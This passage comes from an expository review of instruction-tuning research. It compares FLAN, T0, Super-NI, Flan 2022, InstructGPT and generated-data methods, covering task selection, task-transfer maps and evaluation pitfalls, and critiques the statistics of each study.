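| CommitmentBank | Inference | 64.1 ± 14.7 | 82.6 ± 4.4 |
| RTE | Inference | 78.3 ± 7.9 | 79.9 ± 6.9 |
| PAWS | Paraphrase detection | 61.5 ± 6.5 | 66.2 ± 0.9 |
| WNLI | Inference | 61.0 ± 10.6 | 55.4 ± 11.0 |
| HellaSwag | Sentence completion | 56.4 ± 0.5 | 59.4 ± 0.2 |

Worked examples reduced the variation on average in every cluster, though not on every dataset. Wei and colleagues suggest that examples help the model understand the output format, which fits Kung and Peng's account. If one wording makes the expected answer less clear than another, an example can clarify it.

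Training on more varied wording helped surprisingly little. When Wei and colleagues trained with one, four or all ten of FLAN's templates per dataset, the number of templates had very little effect on held-out tasks, and none once each cluster had four datasets. They suggest that a model this large may not easily overfit to a single task. But the experiment measured average performance, so it doesn't show whether extra templates made the model's answers more consistent.

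### Instruction tuning and in-context examples

If instruction tuning mostly teaches a model what kind of answer to give, a few examples in the prompt might do much the same for an untuned model. In *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*, Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025) instruction-tuned 90 models on 37 FLAN tasks, starting from LLaMA-2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters and Mistral with 7 billion. They compared the tuned models, prompted without examples, with the original models, prompted with examples.

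The two sets of scores had a statistically significant correlation across tasks. On difficult BIG-Bench tasks that were unlike the training tasks, the tuned models could solve only what the original models could already solve from examples. To avoid penalizing answers for their wording, Bigoulaeva and colleagues scored them by similarity of meaning instead of exact match.

Bigoulaeva and colleagues also trained some models to write their own examples of a task before answering. They then gave these examples to the original, untuned model and concluded from its performance that the tuned models could generalize appropriately to new tasks. This is some evidence of real instruction following, because a model has to work out what a task is before it can write useful examples of it.

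Both kinds of model performed worse when the labels "Premise" and "Hypothesis" in the prompt became "Input 1" and "Input 2". Tuned models evidently still used familiar words as clues, as Webson and Pavlick's models had with "yes" and "no".

Bigoulaeva and colleagues conclude that pretraining limits what instruction-tuned models can do, and that tuning doesn't add fundamentally new abilities. The correlation alone is weak support for this, because some tasks are harder than others for almost any model, which would make the scores correlate anyway. The shared failures on BIG-Bench are better support, but they come from a few tasks and fairly small models, so they don't show that larger models or other kinds of training have the same limits.

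### The Task-Specificity Score

These experiments test whether models need instructions. A related question is whether the training examples require them. If a review is positive and the answer is "yes", the instruction might have been to say whether the critic liked the film, whether the critic would recommend it, or whether the review is favorable. The same answer fits all three instructions, so the example teaches a model little about how they differ.

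Kadasi, Upperwal and Singh (2026), in *Task-Specificity Score*, measure this for each example. A language model reads the input X, without the answer, and writes K other instructions that someone might plausibly give for it. A second model then calculates the probability of the stored answer Y under the real instruction I and under each alternative I_k:

TSS = ln [ p(Y | I, X) / ((1/K) × sum of p(Y | I_k, X) over all k) ]

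Suppose the answer has a probability of 0.20 under the real instruction and 0.12, 0.05, 0.02 and 0.01 under four alternatives. The alternatives average 0.05, so the score is ln(0.20 / 0.05) = ln 4, or about 1.39. If they also averaged 0.20, the score would be ln 1 = 0, meaning the real instruction made the answer no more likely than the alternatives did on average. A negative score means the answer is more likely, on average, under the alternatives.

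The average over alternative instructions approximates p(Y | X), the probability of the answer when the instruction is unknown, so the score estimates how much information the instruction provides about the answer. Kadasi and colleagues used only four alternatives, and with so few, the estimate can depend heavily on which ones the model writes.

The basic score also favors long answers. If the real instruction makes each token twice as likely, a one-token answer scores ln 2, or 0.69, while a ten-token answer scores 10 × ln 2, or 6.9. A second version, TSS++, uses the average log probability per token, written s(I), and compares the real instruction with the alternatives that fit the answer best:

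TSS++ = ln [ e^(s(I)/τ) / (e^(s(I)/τ) + sum of e^(s(I_h)/τ) over the hard alternatives) ] + α × s(I)

Here τ controls how sharply the score separates the instructions. The last term, with weight α, rewards answers to which the model assigns high probability under the real instruction, a rough measure of quality.

Kadasi and colleagues used the scores to select training data for three small models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. They drew the data from Alpaca, Dolly-15K (another set of instructions and responses) and NI-20, which covers 20 task types from Super-NI. They then added up each model's results on four benchmarks, for a maximum total of 400.

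With 5% of the data, a version of TSS or TSS++ gave the best result in eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset. The average gain over a random 5% was 0.7 points in total, or less than 0.2 per benchmark. With 15%, the two scores gave the best result in five of the nine combinations. The largest gain was for Llama with 45% of Alpaca, where TSS++ reached 147.3, compared with 141.2 for random selection and 139.4 for the full dataset.

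The small gains are hard to distinguish from luck. Kadasi and colleagues compared seven methods, including random selection, and reported the best. If all seven were equally good, random selection would win only about one time in seven, and it won one of nine comparisons at the 5% data level. Four of the seven were versions of TSS or TSS++, which made a win for one of them more likely. Five of the eight wins for TSS and TSS++ came from versions that weight examples instead of discarding them. According to the method's description, these weights apply to the full dataset, which would make the comparison with a random 5% uneven.

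The NI-20 results also separate the effect of choosing examples from the effect of using fewer:

| Model | Before training | All of NI-20 | Random 5% | Best result at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 1 billion parameters | 129.9 | 129.0 | 130.5 | 132.1 (TSS) |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 127.5 | 132.9 | 140.6 | 140.6 (random) |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | 154.2 | 151.6 | 154.4 | 155.2 (weighted TSS++) |

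All three models did better with a random 5% than with the full set, and for Llama and Qwen3 this gain accounts for most or all of the improvement. The benchmarks test science questions, general knowledge, sentence completion and resistance to common misconceptions. None measures whether a model changes its answer when the instruction changes, so the results don't show whether more specific training examples make a model follow instructions more closely.

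## Experiments on how many tasks to train on, and which

Besides the instructions, researchers have varied the number of training tasks, the number of instances per task and the size of the model. Most results from 2021 to 2023 favored training on more tasks. Two studies from 2026 suggest that the choice of tasks matters more than the number.

### Adding tasks

Wei and colleagues trained FLAN on one to seven clusters of datasets, adding one cluster at a time. They held out natural language inference, closed-book question answering and commonsense reasoning, and dropped two other clusters that were too similar to these. Average performance on the held-out clusters rose with every addition except sentiment analysis, and was still rising at seven clusters (about 40 datasets).

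Wei and colleagues added the clusters in a single order, from most datasets to fewest. Sentiment analysis may be of little use for these tests, or the earlier clusters may already have provided the same benefit. The researchers note that the experiment can't show which cluster contributes the most.

*Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* compares three versions of T0, trained on 39, 49 and 55 datasets. Median accuracy on five held-out inference tests rose with each increase. However, the added datasets included sentence completion, which T0's creators had originally held out partly because it might be too similar to inference. Some of the gain could therefore come from practice on a related task rather than from the larger number of datasets.

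Wang and colleagues tested many more tasks. They trained T5 with 3 billion parameters on random subsets of Super-NI's 757 English training tasks, so the result doesn't depend on one order of adding them. The ROUGE-L score grew log-linearly with the number of tasks, from 48.4 with 128 tasks to 54.3 with all 757. That is about 2.3 points per doubling, and at that rate the next 2.3 points would require another 757 tasks.

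Adding instances helped far less than adding tasks. Performance stopped improving at 64 instances per task, about 2% of the average Super-NI task's 3,106. Wang and colleagues warn that more instances lengthen training and risk overfitting to the training tasks. At 64 instances each, 757 tasks provide 48,448 examples, while Flan 2022 has 15 million. The total number of examples is therefore a poor guide to how well a collection prepares a model for new tasks.

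### Known tasks and new tasks

Longpre and colleagues ran a similar experiment on Flan 2022. They trained five sizes of T5 on random sets of 8, 25, 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800 tasks, and on the full collection. Every set included the same eight "held-in" tasks, four on question answering and four on inference. They could then compare performance on these eight with performance on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark in 57 subjects that was not in the training data.

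| | Held-in tasks | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of adding tasks | Scores peaked at around 200 tasks, then fell | Scores rose log-linearly |
| Effect of model size | Larger models peaked later and lost less | All but the smallest model did best with the full collection |

Performance on held-in tasks probably falls because those tasks become a smaller share of the training. If all tasks have equal weight, the eight held-in tasks make up 4% of the training at 200 tasks and 0.4% in the full collection. The earlier rise is more surprising, because adding nearly 200 other tasks improved performance on tasks that were already in the training set. Someone who needs a model for a few known tasks might therefore do best with a moderate number of training tasks, while someone who can't predict the tasks has more reason to use the whole collection.

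Longpre and colleagues caution that this analysis counts all tasks as equal. They also trained models on the collection with one source left out at a time, giving the remaining sources equal weight:

| Source left out | Tasks or datasets, by its makers' count | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.3 |
| Super-NI | 1,556 tasks used in Flan 2022 | 46.8 |
| FLAN | 62 datasets | 45.7 |
| The part of P3 that isn't in FLAN | – | 44.7 |

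Removing Super-NI, which supplies most of the tasks, lowered the MMLU score by only half a point, while removing FLAN lowered it by 1.6 points. Longpre and colleagues report that the OPT-IML developers also found limited benefits from Super-NI and attributed this to its unusual input format. MMLU may favor the other two sources because they contain many short questions in a similar style. Even so, going from 280 to 1,836 tasks does not necessarily help much if nearly all the new ones come from one source.

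### Model size

Wei and colleagues also compared five model sizes on the same held-out clusters. Instruction tuning greatly improved the models with 68 and 137 billion parameters, but made those with 422 million, 2 billion and 8 billion worse at held-out tasks. Wei and colleagues suggested that learning about 40 training tasks might use up all of a small model's capacity, while a large model would have room left to learn to follow instructions in general.

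Later results did not fit this explanation. In the T0 experiments, a T5 model with only 3 billion parameters improved on held-out tasks. On Super-NI, scores rose steadily from the smallest T5 to the largest. A T5 with 770 million parameters scored 48.0 after training on 757 tasks, almost the same as the 3-billion-parameter model after 128 tasks. Both did far better than an untuned T5 with 11 billion parameters, which scored 30.2.

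*Multitask Prompted Training* discusses this conflict and offers two possible reasons. The first is that the models differ in design and pretraining. FLAN's model is decoder-only, so a single network reads and writes text from left to right. T5 is an encoder-decoder model, in which one part processes the whole input and another writes the answer. T5 was also pretrained mainly to fill in missing pieces of text, which had often worked better than predicting the next word. *What Language Model Architecture and Pretraining Objective Work Best for Zero-Shot Generalization?* (2022) raises the same possibility and compares six combinations of architecture and pretraining objective.

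But a decoder-only design doesn't necessarily prevent small models from improving. Kung and Peng's decoder-only LLaMA model, with 7 billion parameters, did much better than random choice on classification tasks after training on Super-NI. They didn't report its performance before that training, but based on its predecessors at this size, one would have expected little or no improvement on new tasks.

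The other proposed reason is that P3's prompts are longer and more varied than FLAN's. In the T0 paper's tests on the 11-billion-parameter model, going from one prompt per dataset to an average of 5.7 raised the median score on 8 of 11 held-out datasets. Adding prompts for tasks other than each dataset's original one brought the average to about eight and raised the median on 9 of 11. Wei and colleagues had found almost no benefit from extra templates, which fits the idea that FLAN's templates were too alike.

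But T0 improved substantially even with one prompt per dataset, so instruction tuning can help without varied prompts. FLAN's data also seems to work on a small T5. Longpre and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter T5 on the original FLAN collection, and it scored 41.4 on MMLU without examples, compared with about 25 for guessing. This test is easier than FLAN's own because the training data included other kinds of question answering.

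The models' starting points could also explain part of the conflict. Before instruction tuning, T5 was close to chance on most of the datasets used to test T0, so its scores had little room to fall. FLAN's pretrained model was better at completing sentences, which is the form of many datasets in commonsense reasoning, one of the three clusters in the size experiment. Even the largest model had mostly failed to improve on such datasets. A small model could therefore have lost some of its ability to complete text without gaining enough elsewhere to make up for it.

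None of these experiments changes the architecture, the prompts or the starting point alone, so they can't show which reason matters most. They do show that 8 billion parameters is not a general threshold for instruction tuning to work.

### The transfer map

A model's average score can rise even when some training tasks make the model worse. Siboni and Rostami (2026) measured the effect of each training task on each held-out task separately in *A Helps B While B Hurts A*.

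They began with 110 neuroscience papers on motor control, all from one research consortium. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini turned passages from the papers into eight types of task:

- filling in a blank;
- answering multiple-choice questions with one correct option;
- answering multiple-choice questions with several correct options;
- matching terms with definitions;
- writing definitions;
- explaining causes;
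- answering multi-hop questions, which require combining two pieces of evidence;
- criticizing a study's methods.

The tasks all used the same set of papers, which kept their subject matter similar, so they would differ mostly in what the model had to do. The training data came from the 88 oldest papers and the test data from the 22 newest.

Each training run used 6,000 examples, divided equally among the chosen tasks. The target, meaning the task on which Siboni and Rostami then tested the model, was never among them. For each target T, they fitted a regression to the results:

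accuracy on T = μ_T + sum of (β_S→T × z_S) over all other tasks S + error

Here z_S is 1 if the mixture includes task S and 0 if it doesn't, μ_T is a constant baseline, and β_S→T is the estimated change in accuracy from including S. For multi-hop questions, they estimated seven such effects from 53 different mixtures. They then subtracted the average effect from each one. Each difference indicates how accuracy changes when S replaces an average task, and the full set of these differences is the transfer map.

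The table shows the part of the map that involves multi-hop questions, for Qwen3-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters. All figures are in percentage points.

| Other task | Its effect on multi-hop accuracy | Effect of multi-hop training on it |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions | +5.27 | −1.24 |
| Causal explanations | +2.55 | +10.71 |
| Filling in a blank | +1.27 | +0.50 |
| Matching terms | +0.75 | +0.07 |
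| Multiple choice, one answer | −0.03 | +0.29 |
| Multiple choice, several answers | −0.09 | +0.69 |
| Critiques | −9.72 | −3.85 |

Training on definitions helps with multi-hop questions, but training on multi-hop questions hurts performance on definitions. The 95% intervals for both effects exclude zero. Such clear reversals occurred in only 3 of 28 pairs for Qwen3-32B and 4 of 28 for Mistral-24B, a model from another developer. The effects in the two directions differed in strength much more often, in about half the pairs for each model.

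### What a gain from more tasks means

Siboni and Rostami next compared two ways to predict a mixture's accuracy, one based on which tasks it contained and the other only on how many. The table shows how much of the variation in accuracy each explained.

| Model and papers | Which tasks | How many tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, neuroscience | 0.768 | 0.114 |
| Mistral-24B, neuroscience | 0.746 | 0.003 |
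| Qwen3-32B, cancer research | 0.557 | 0.153 |

An equation with seven effects can normally fit existing results better than one with a single slope. These figures mostly avoid that problem because each mixture was predicted from a fit to the other mixtures.

They also proved a lemma about what a gain from more tasks can mean. Suppose there is a separate benefit γ for every task in the mixture, whatever that task is. With d tasks, the regression gains a term γd. But d is simply the sum of all the z_S, since each included task adds 1. For any number c, therefore:

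sum of (β_S + c) × z_S + (γ − c) × d = sum of β_S × z_S + γ × d

Raising every task's own effect by c and lowering the general benefit by c leaves all the predictions unchanged, so no amount of data can separate a benefit of having more tasks from the average effect of the tasks. The lemma also shows that the slope of a straight line fitted to accuracy against the number of tasks is a weighted average of the individual effects. The weights are equal if every task appears equally often at every mixture size.

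As a hypothetical example, suppose accuracy starts at 20%, task A adds 4 points, task B adds 3 and task C subtracts 4.

| Number of tasks | Accuracy of each mixture | Average |
|---|---|---|
| One | A: 24; B: 23; C: 16 | 21 |
| Two | A and B: 27; A and C: 20; B and C: 19 | 22 |
| Three | A, B and C: 23 | 23 |

Of the three tasks, task C lowers accuracy every time it is added, and the best mixture leaves it out. The average still rises by a point with each added task.

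Similarly, the gains from adding tasks in FLAN, Super-NI and Flan 2022 are evidence that the average added task helped, but they don't show that every task did. Even the average effect can depend on the target. For Qwen3-32B, each added task raised accuracy on causal explanations by about 2.9 points but lowered accuracy on definitions by 0.8.

The earlier results still have some use despite the lemma. Someone building a general-purpose model rarely knows which tasks users will bring, so they have no single target to guide their selection of training tasks. If the average task helps across many targets, adding tasks is a reasonable choice. A harmful task also does less damage in a large collection. It makes up a seventh of the training in an equal mixture of seven tasks, but less than 0.2% in an equal mixture of 757.

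The simple regression is also unlikely to describe a collection that large. If each task had a fixed effect and these effects added up, each new task would bring the same gain on average. But Super-NI's gains shrink as the number of tasks grows, presumably because new tasks overlap more and more with earlier ones.

### Choosing tasks for a target

Siboni and Rostami chose a mixture by keeping every task with a positive estimated effect on the target. When the target was multi-hop questions, they kept tasks on definitions, causal explanations, filling in blanks and term matching. The table shows Qwen3-32B's accuracy on two targets.

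| Target | Before training | Trained on all seven other tasks | Trained on the selected tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-hop questions | 20% | 22% | 34% |
| Critiques | 7% | 8% | 16% |

Most of the multi-hop gain came from leaving out critiques. A mixture of the other six tasks scored 32.1%, so further selection added only about 2 points. Siboni and Rostami don't know why critiques interfere so strongly. Answer length doesn't seem to explain it, since definitions and critiques have answers of similar length but opposite effects.

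They recorded their predictions before training on the selected mixtures. Across eight combinations of model, papers and target, the predicted gains were off by 2.3 points on average, compared with 6.2 for a prediction of no change. Accuracy rose in six cases and fell in two, by too little to distinguish from zero. The mixtures selected for Qwen3-32B also beat the full mixture in 11 of 12 comparisons on smaller Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters.

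This is good evidence that the map can predict results for new mixtures of the same tasks, but much weaker evidence about other collections, because the main results come from one narrow set of papers. With 951 abstracts on cancer immunotherapy, the new map's correlation with the earlier ones was only 0.28 to 0.55, while the two models' maps for neuroscience had a correlation of 0.88 with each other. The cancer test was about a tenth as large, so some of the disagreement may be noise.

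The models had also learned to follow instructions before the experiment, so the study is about adapting such a model to a specialized subject, whereas FLAN, T0 and Tk-Instruct started with models that had only been pretrained. Selecting tasks for one target lowered average accuracy on the other tasks by 2.4 points compared with training on everything.

Two features of the design make the individual effects harder to interpret. The total was fixed at 6,000 examples, so a mixture of four tasks had 1,500 examples of each, while a mixture of seven had 857. Some of the benefit of leaving a task out may therefore come from training on more examples of the remaining tasks. Also, a program graded the written answers by their similarity to answers from GPT-5-mini, and no human reviewers checked the quality of the written answers.

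The map also ignores the order of training, which can affect accuracy. When Siboni and Rostami trained three smaller models on definitions and critiques in separate blocks, multi-hop accuracy was 8 to 10 points higher with definitions last than with definitions first. They had used the map to predict order effects for five pairs of tasks, but the prediction held only for this pair.

Picking the tasks whose questions and answers most resemble the target's takes less computation. On the neuroscience papers, these selections scored 3 to 16 points below the map's selections for multi-hop questions and critiques. The five tasks that the similarity method picked for multi-hop questions included critiques, the most harmful task. These comparisons used one run per mixture, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

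### SUPERNOVA: Super-NI tasks for reinforcement learning

In the SUPERNOVA experiments of April 2026, Suvarna and colleagues studied how to select Super-NI tasks for reinforcement learning. The model attempts each question several times, and each final answer earns a reward of 1 if it matches the stored answer and 0 otherwise.

Many Super-NI tasks need rewriting before a program can check answers in this way. Suvarna and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to combine each instance with its task definition and rewrite it as either an open question with a short answer or a multiple-choice question with 2 to 10 options. One source task is to judge whether a perspective supports or undermines a claim. In one instance, the claim is that children should not inherit vast wealth, and the perspective is that inherited wealth makes people put less effort into training and education. The rewritten question lists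 "Supports" and "Undermines" as options A and B, and the answer is A.

In a manual check of questions from eight tasks, GPT-5-mini had followed its instructions 98.4% of the time. But rewriting can introduce problems. A ten-option version of another question from the same task has "Undermines" as its correct answer and lists "Contradicts" as a wrong option. A model could reasonably choose either, but only "Undermines" is rewarded.

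Next, Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion parameters, attempted each question eight times. Suvarna and colleagues removed questions that it always or never answered correctly. The reason is clear from how their training method turns rewards into a learning signal. For attempt i, with reward r_i, the signal is

A_i = r_i − average reward over all attempts at the question

If two of eight attempts are correct, the average is 0.25. Each correct attempt then has an A_i of 0.75 and each wrong one has an A_i of −0.25, so training makes the correct attempts more likely. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every A_i is zero and the question contributes nothing to training.

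### Training on each task separately

Training on every Super-NI task would have taken too much computing power, so Suvarna and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 which tasks were suitable for reasoning and drew 83 of those at random. They trained Qwen3-0.6B on each task separately, using 500 questions, and tested it on a small part of BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH), a set of 23 difficult reasoning tasks. The score is the share of questions that the model answered correctly at least once in eight attempts.

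Scores ranged from 13.9% after training on a task about choosing the right ending for a story to 21.5% after training on the task about claims and perspectives. Training on several tasks made the model worse. This is direct evidence, from one of the main collections, that some tasks are more useful as training data than others.

Suvarna and colleagues then looked for a way to predict which tasks would help with less computation. They tried the similarity in meaning between the training and test questions, their similarity in wording, and how often the untrained model got a task right. All three correlated only weakly with the scores. Broad task categories were not reliable predictors either. Multi-hop reasoning and coreference were the best categories on average, but the single best task belonged to inference, which ranked in the middle.

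Chance could account for some of this. The study had just over 100 training runs, so most of the 83 tasks must have had only one. With that many tasks, the highest and lowest scores would be several points apart even if all the tasks were equally useful. Noise would also weaken the correlation between the scores and any predictor, even a good one. Siboni and Rostami found the same problem with a different method, which makes the failure of similarity more convincing.

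### Mixing the best tasks

Suvarna and colleagues compared two methods of combining tasks. Macro mixing takes the top N tasks by average score. Micro mixing ranks the tasks separately for each of BBEH's 23 tasks, takes the top N from each ranking, and removes duplicates. They kept the amount of training the same in both.

| N | Macro mixing | Micro mixing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.5% | 18.3% |
| 2 | 21.7% | 22.8% |
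| 4 | 17.4% | 18.7% |
| 8 | 17.0% | 18.0% |
| 16 | 18.3% | 20.2% |

They concluded that mixing more tasks doesn't always help and that micro mixing with N = 2 works best. But N means different things in the two columns. With N = 2, macro mixing uses 2 tasks, while micro mixing uses 31. These are the two best mixtures, and their scores are only 1.1 points apart. Micro mixing with N = 1 uses 16 tasks and scored 4.5 points lower than the 31-task mixture.

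These results don't support a simple rule about the best number of tasks. The scores also rise and fall irregularly, which suggests a good deal of noise. The same questions were used both to rank the tasks and to compare the mixtures, so the winning score of 22.8% is probably somewhat too high.

Making the questions harder didn't improve on this score. Suvarna and colleagues tried changes such as adding irrelevant context, misleading hints or a flawed line of reasoning, without changing the correct answer. When they mixed the altered questions with the originals, scores ranged from 18.3% to 22.6%.

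### Benchmarks not used for selection

The final dataset uses the 31 tasks in the best mixture. Suvarna and colleagues tested it on four benchmarks that they had not used to select tasks. Again, a question counts as solved if at least one of eight attempts is correct.

| Benchmark | Qwen3-0.6B, before → after | Change for Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard | 52.4% → 81.5% | +4.9 points |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 34.4% → 49.4% | +21 points |
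| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 55.3% → 56.2% | +4.8 points |
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 71.9% → 71.4% | +3.8 points |

For the smaller model, nearly all the gain came from BIG-Bench Hard and ZebraLogic. Both resemble BBEH, the benchmark used for selection. BIG-Bench Hard is its easier predecessor, and BBEH includes logic puzzles like ZebraLogic's. Scores on the other two benchmarks, which are less similar to BBEH, hardly changed. The larger model improved on all four, which is better evidence that the training helps with reasoning more broadly.

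Allowing eight attempts also makes the scores harder to interpret. On a question with ten options, eight independent random guesses include the right answer 57% of the time. MMLU-Pro questions have up to ten options, so the smaller model's scores of 55% and 56% are no better than guessing. On a yes-or-no question, eight guesses almost always include the right answer. A model could raise its score on some tasks just by varying its answers more or by giving them in a form the program can read.

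Suvarna and colleagues compared the finished dataset with other reasoning datasets, but not with an equally large random selection from Super-NI, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from their choice of tasks. Training on 31 tasks chosen at random might have produced much of it.

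## Comparisons with other kinds of training data

Better task selection can improve a collection, but a different kind of data might work even better. Researchers test this by training copies of the same pretrained model on different datasets and comparing them. Models trained on task collections do well on many academic tests, but their replies to open-ended requests get low ratings from people and other models.

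### The main collections on one model

Longpre and colleagues trained a T5 model with 3 billion parameters on each of the three large collections, and another on Flan 2022, which merges them. They tested all four models on MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard.

| Training data | MMLU, zero-shot | MMLU, few-shot | BIG-Bench Hard, zero-shot | BIG-Bench Hard, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super-NI | 35.6 | 31.1 | 10.4 | 15.6 |
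| FLAN | 41.4 | 34.8 | 28.1 | 28.3 |
| P3 | 46.1 | 34.1 | 26.0 | 30.8 |
| Flan 2022 | 50.3 | 52.4 | 26.2 | 39.3 |

Flan 2022 leads on zero-shot MMLU by 4.2 points and on few-shot MMLU by 17.6. The few-shot lead is partly due to training on prompts with worked examples. Flan 2022 mixes prompts with and without them, while Longpre and colleagues describe the earlier collections as aimed at zero-shot prompts. On zero-shot BIG-Bench Hard, the original FLAN does slightly better than the merged Flan 2022 collection. Super-NI comes last on every test, despite having by far the most tasks of the three.

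Longpre and colleagues then removed one feature of Flan 2022 at a time:

| Feature removed | MMLU, zero-shot | MMLU, few-shot | BIG-Bench Hard, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3 | 52.4 | 39.3 |
| Chain-of-thought examples | 47.5 | 46.9 | 30.0 |
| Few-shot templates | 47.3 | 38.7 | 30.8 |
| Balanced weighting of the sources | 45.4 | 45.8 | 24.3 |
| Inverted tasks | 41.7 | 41.2 | 24.2 |

Removing the inverted tasks lowered zero-shot MMLU scores by 8.6 points but did not lower zero-shot scores on tasks from the training set. This suggests that inversion helps by adding variety, which matters more for new tasks than for familiar ones. Training with few-shot templates helped even when the test prompt contained no examples. In a separate experiment, making 5% of the training prompts few-shot greatly improved zero-shot performance.

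The individual losses are hard to interpret, though. On zero-shot MMLU they add up to 19.3 points, more than the gap between Flan 2022 and Super-NI. Without inverted tasks, the merged collection scores below P3, one of the collections it includes. Either the features depend heavily on each other or scores vary by several points from run to run. Longpre and colleagues give only one score per version, so their results don't show which explanation is right.

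### InstructGPT and requests from customers

Every MMLU question has one right answer, but users often want something open-ended, such as a story or a list of ideas. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) tested how well task collections prepare a model for such requests. Most of its prompts came from customers who had tried early versions of InstructGPT on OpenAI's website.

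OpenAI built InstructGPT in three steps. First, about 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on roughly 13,000 of these demonstrations. The contractors then ranked outputs from the resulting models, and OpenAI trained a reward model to predict which output they would prefer. Finally, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train the fine-tuned model to produce outputs that the reward model scored higher.

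For comparison, Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on about a million examples from FLAN and, separately, on about a million from T0++'s training data. From each training run they kept the version that the reward model scored highest, which should have helped these models. Contractors then compared outputs on prompts from customers who had contributed no training data.

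| Model, all with 175 billion parameters | How often contractors preferred it to the model trained only on demonstrations | How often they preferred InstructGPT to it |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 73.4% | – |
| GPT-3 trained on FLAN | 29.8% | 78% |
| GPT-3 trained on T0++ data | 26.8% | 79% |

The contractors also rated outputs from 1 to 7. On these requests, the FLAN and T0 models, trained on a million task examples, scored higher than plain GPT-3 but only about the same as GPT-3 with a carefully chosen introduction to each prompt. Two of the researchers had each spent an hour looking for such an introduction, and the comparison used the better one.

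InstructGPT differs from the models trained on task collections in both data and training method, because only InstructGPT had reinforcement learning. The middle column is better evidence about the data, because the model trained on demonstrations and the two trained on task collections all started from GPT-3 and used ordinary fine-tuning. Training on about 13,000 demonstrations clearly beat training on a million task examples.

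Ouyang and colleagues offer two explanations. First, researchers design public datasets around tasks that a program can grade, such as classification and question answering. Those two tasks made up only about 18% of customers' requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. Second, public datasets rarely contain inputs as varied as those real users care about.

InstructGPT also had an advantage in its evaluation, because the test prompts came from the same service as most of its training prompts. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that such prompts probably put plain GPT-3 at a disadvantage. A second group of contractors, who had produced no training data, preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the first group did, so the result doesn't depend on the tastes of a few people. Tk-Instruct had a similar advantage when it outperformed InstructGPT on Super-NI, because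 it was trained on other tasks from that collection. Together, the two results show that each kind of data prepares a model best for requests like its own.

The trade-off also works in the other direction. During reinforcement learning, InstructGPT got worse at several academic tasks, including DROP, HellaSwag and French-to-English translation. Ouyang and colleagues greatly reduced these losses by mixing in more pretraining. They concluded that training on both kinds of data would produce the most broadly capable model.

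### Generating data from a few seed tasks

Few research groups had OpenAI's stream of customer prompts or its contractors. Two papers from December 2022 had a language model write the training data instead. Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Instruct*, began with 175 tasks that they and their labmates had written, each with one instance. GPT-3 expanded this pool in repeated rounds:

1. A program puts eight instructions from the pool into a prompt, six by people and two by the model, and GPT-3 continues the list with new ones.
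2. GPT-3 decides whether each new instruction describes a classification task.
3. For most tasks, GPT-3 writes an input and then the output. For classification, it writes the possible labels first and then an input to fit each label. Otherwise its inputs tend to share one label. For a task about detecting grammar errors, for example, it usually wrote correct sentences.
4. The program discards any instruction whose ROUGE-L similarity to an existing one is 0.7 or higher on a scale from 0 to 1, along with those that mention images and other things a text model can't process. It also removes faulty instances, such as outputs that repeat the input. The remaining tasks join the pool.

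Self-Instruct produced 52,445 instructions with 82,439 instances. One of the researchers checked 200 of the instructions, with one instance for each, and found that 92% described a valid task, but only 58% of the outputs were correct and acceptable. The instruction, input and output were all valid in 54% of cases.

In *Unnatural Instructions*, Honovich, Scialom and colleagues (2022) started with only 15 seed examples, all from Super-NI's training tasks. They showed three at a time to a later version of InstructGPT, which wrote a fourth. The same model then wrote the new example's output in a separate step where, for accuracy, it always chose the most probable next word. They collected 68,478 examples this way and expanded them to 240,670 by having a model reword the instructions. Of 200 examples they checked, 56.5% were correct.

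They then trained T5 models with 11 billion parameters on this data and on Super-NI. The table gives zero-shot scores. Each test uses its own scale.

| Test | 64,000 Super-NI examples | 64,000 generated examples | 240,670 generated examples, with rewordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super-NI | 54.0 | 51.9 | 49.3 |
| Six of T0's held-out datasets | 44.0 | 45.7 | 49.0 |
| BIG-Bench Hard, original format | 10.2 | 16.0 | 28.1 |
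| BIG-Bench Hard, as questions with instructions | 29.7 | 29.5 | 29.4 |
| LMentry (very simple language tasks) | 34.6 | 42.0 | 50.7 |

The paper's introduction reports gains of 18 points on BIG-Bench Hard and 16 on LMentry when only the data changes. Those figures match the last column, where the generated set is almost four times as large. With equal amounts of data, the gains are 5.8 and 7.4 points.

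On BIG-Bench Hard, the score nearly tripled between the first and last columns when the tasks were in their original format, but it didn't change when the same tasks were written as questions with clear instructions. The generated data therefore made the model better at handling unfamiliar formats, but apparently no better at the underlying tasks. The rewordings lowered the Super-NI score, probably because they made the training data look less like Super-NI.

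Calling such data nearly free of human labor is a little misleading, because the useful answers came from InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI had already trained on human work. When plain GPT-3 wrote both the inputs and the outputs, a model trained on 2,000 examples scored 4.1 on a Super-NI validation set. The score rose to 44.2 when the later InstructGPT wrote the outputs, and to 48.7 when it wrote the inputs as well. GPT-3 often began with the right answer but then failed to stop. Wang, Kordi and colleagues also suspected that this version of InstructGPT had seen Super-NI's test set, which could have helped any model trained on its outputs.

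### Requests written to resemble those of users

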